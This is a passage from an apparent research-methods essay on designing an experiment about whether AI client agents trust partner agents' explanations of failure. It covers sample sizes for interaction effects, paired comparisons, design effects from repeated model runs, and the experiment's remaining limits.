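The researchers would need more cases to show that explanations work better when clients can verify them, because they would be comparing two differences, each with its own error. If the rise is 15 points with verification and zero without it, each of the four groups needs about 340 cases. Keeping the original group size in this situation would cut the power from 80% to 51%, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. If unverifiable explanations have half the effect instead of none, each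 group needs about 1,360 cases, or 5,440 in all, compared with a total of 340 for the original two groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman reaches the same factor of 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by assuming that the difference between two effects is half the size of the main one. Psychologists have often ignored this problem. According to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, the median power to detect such differences was only 18% in 159 recent studies.

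Showing that wording adds nothing is harder still, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the true difference is smaller. With a margin of 5 percentage points either way and hiring rates around 55%, they would need about 1,700 cases per group.

The experiment can use fewer cases with language models than with people, because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier cases. The researchers can show the same partner's record to one copy with a log and to another with an explanation, then compare the two choices. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing results like this because some cases are easier than others for everyone. If the correlation between paired choices is 0.5, the researchers need half as many cases, or about 850 for the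 comparison of wording.

A full experiment might therefore use 850 partner histories for each combination of cause and record, or 3,400 in total. Each history would be used in eight conditions: nothing, a placebo, a log or an explanation, each with and without verification. That makes 27,200 choices, plus another 27,200 responses from the copies that state their beliefs. Most of the expense would come from producing the histories, since every partner has to do its eight jobs.

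### Why repeated runs are not new cases

If the researchers ran the same model 850 times on one history, they would learn how that model responds to that history, which might depend on an odd phrase in it. They would learn little about explanations in general, although the experiment would be much easier to run. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this among the threats to research on language models and gives the example of a study that treats 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants.

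Statisticians measure the problem by the design effect, which is how many times more answers a study needs because some of them resemble each other:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of answers per history and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same history. With 17 histories, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 170 answers are equivalent to only about 31 independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same 17 histories could never raise that number above 34.

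*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows this problem in practice. Its sample-size calculations called for 55 pairs of results per model for one measure and 92 results per group for another. But the study ran each task 13 times, and the design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. The strength of the evidence therefore depended on the number of tasks, which was 36 and had not been set by any calculation.

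New histories can also resemble each other. Chu and Huang built their 324 scenarios from 74 templates, so they kept all the scenarios from one template together when they estimated the uncertainty of their results. Researchers running the marketplace should do the same for partners that share a set of documents. In the markets where partners learn, each market counts as one case, because each partner's success with an excuse affects what the others say.

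Setting the model's temperature to zero makes its answers nearly repeatable but doesn't solve the problem. A client that would otherwise hire a certain partner 60% of the time would then hire it every time. Miller points out that this changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variation between cases.

The models are also a small sample. Didenko and colleagues report that with only 11 to 20 models, standard tests give false alarms 8 to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An experiment with eight models can support firm conclusions about those eight, but it can't establish how language models in general respond to explanations.

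### What would remain unsettled

The partners in this experiment fail in competence, because of a bad tool or bad instructions. Clients might respond differently to the same kind of explanation from a partner that had cheated a client. Clients in the main experiment also know the odds, the stakes and the share of false claims, but a real client would have to estimate them. If explanations failed even under these conditions, that would be strong evidence against them, but if they worked, they might still fail in a real market. The payoffs are also only numbers in a prompt, and a model may be more or less careful with its owner's money.

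Results can go out of date too. Lin cites a study that found large changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between March and June 2023, though the model's name stayed the same. The researchers should publish their histories and prompts so that others can repeat the experiment on each new generation of models.

A single hiring decision also can't show what happens in a long relationship. A client might accept a partner's first excuse, doubt the fifth, and eventually agree on new terms that make excuses unnecessary. The 50-round markets would show some of this, but their partners can't change owners, models or lines of business, as real partners might over several years.

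Marketplaces where software agents already hire each other could supply some of the missing data. Researchers could use their logs to see which excuses agents give, how often reliable and unreliable agents give them, and whether clients come back. But agents that explain themselves may also be better run, so more repeat business would not prove that explaining helped. To test that, a marketplace could show partners' explanations to only a random half of clients, much as Uber varied its apologies, and compare how many jobs succeeded and how much each group spent on checks. Even then, it would have no record of how a partner would have performed for the clients that declined it, whereas in the experiment the researchers can run those jobs anyway.
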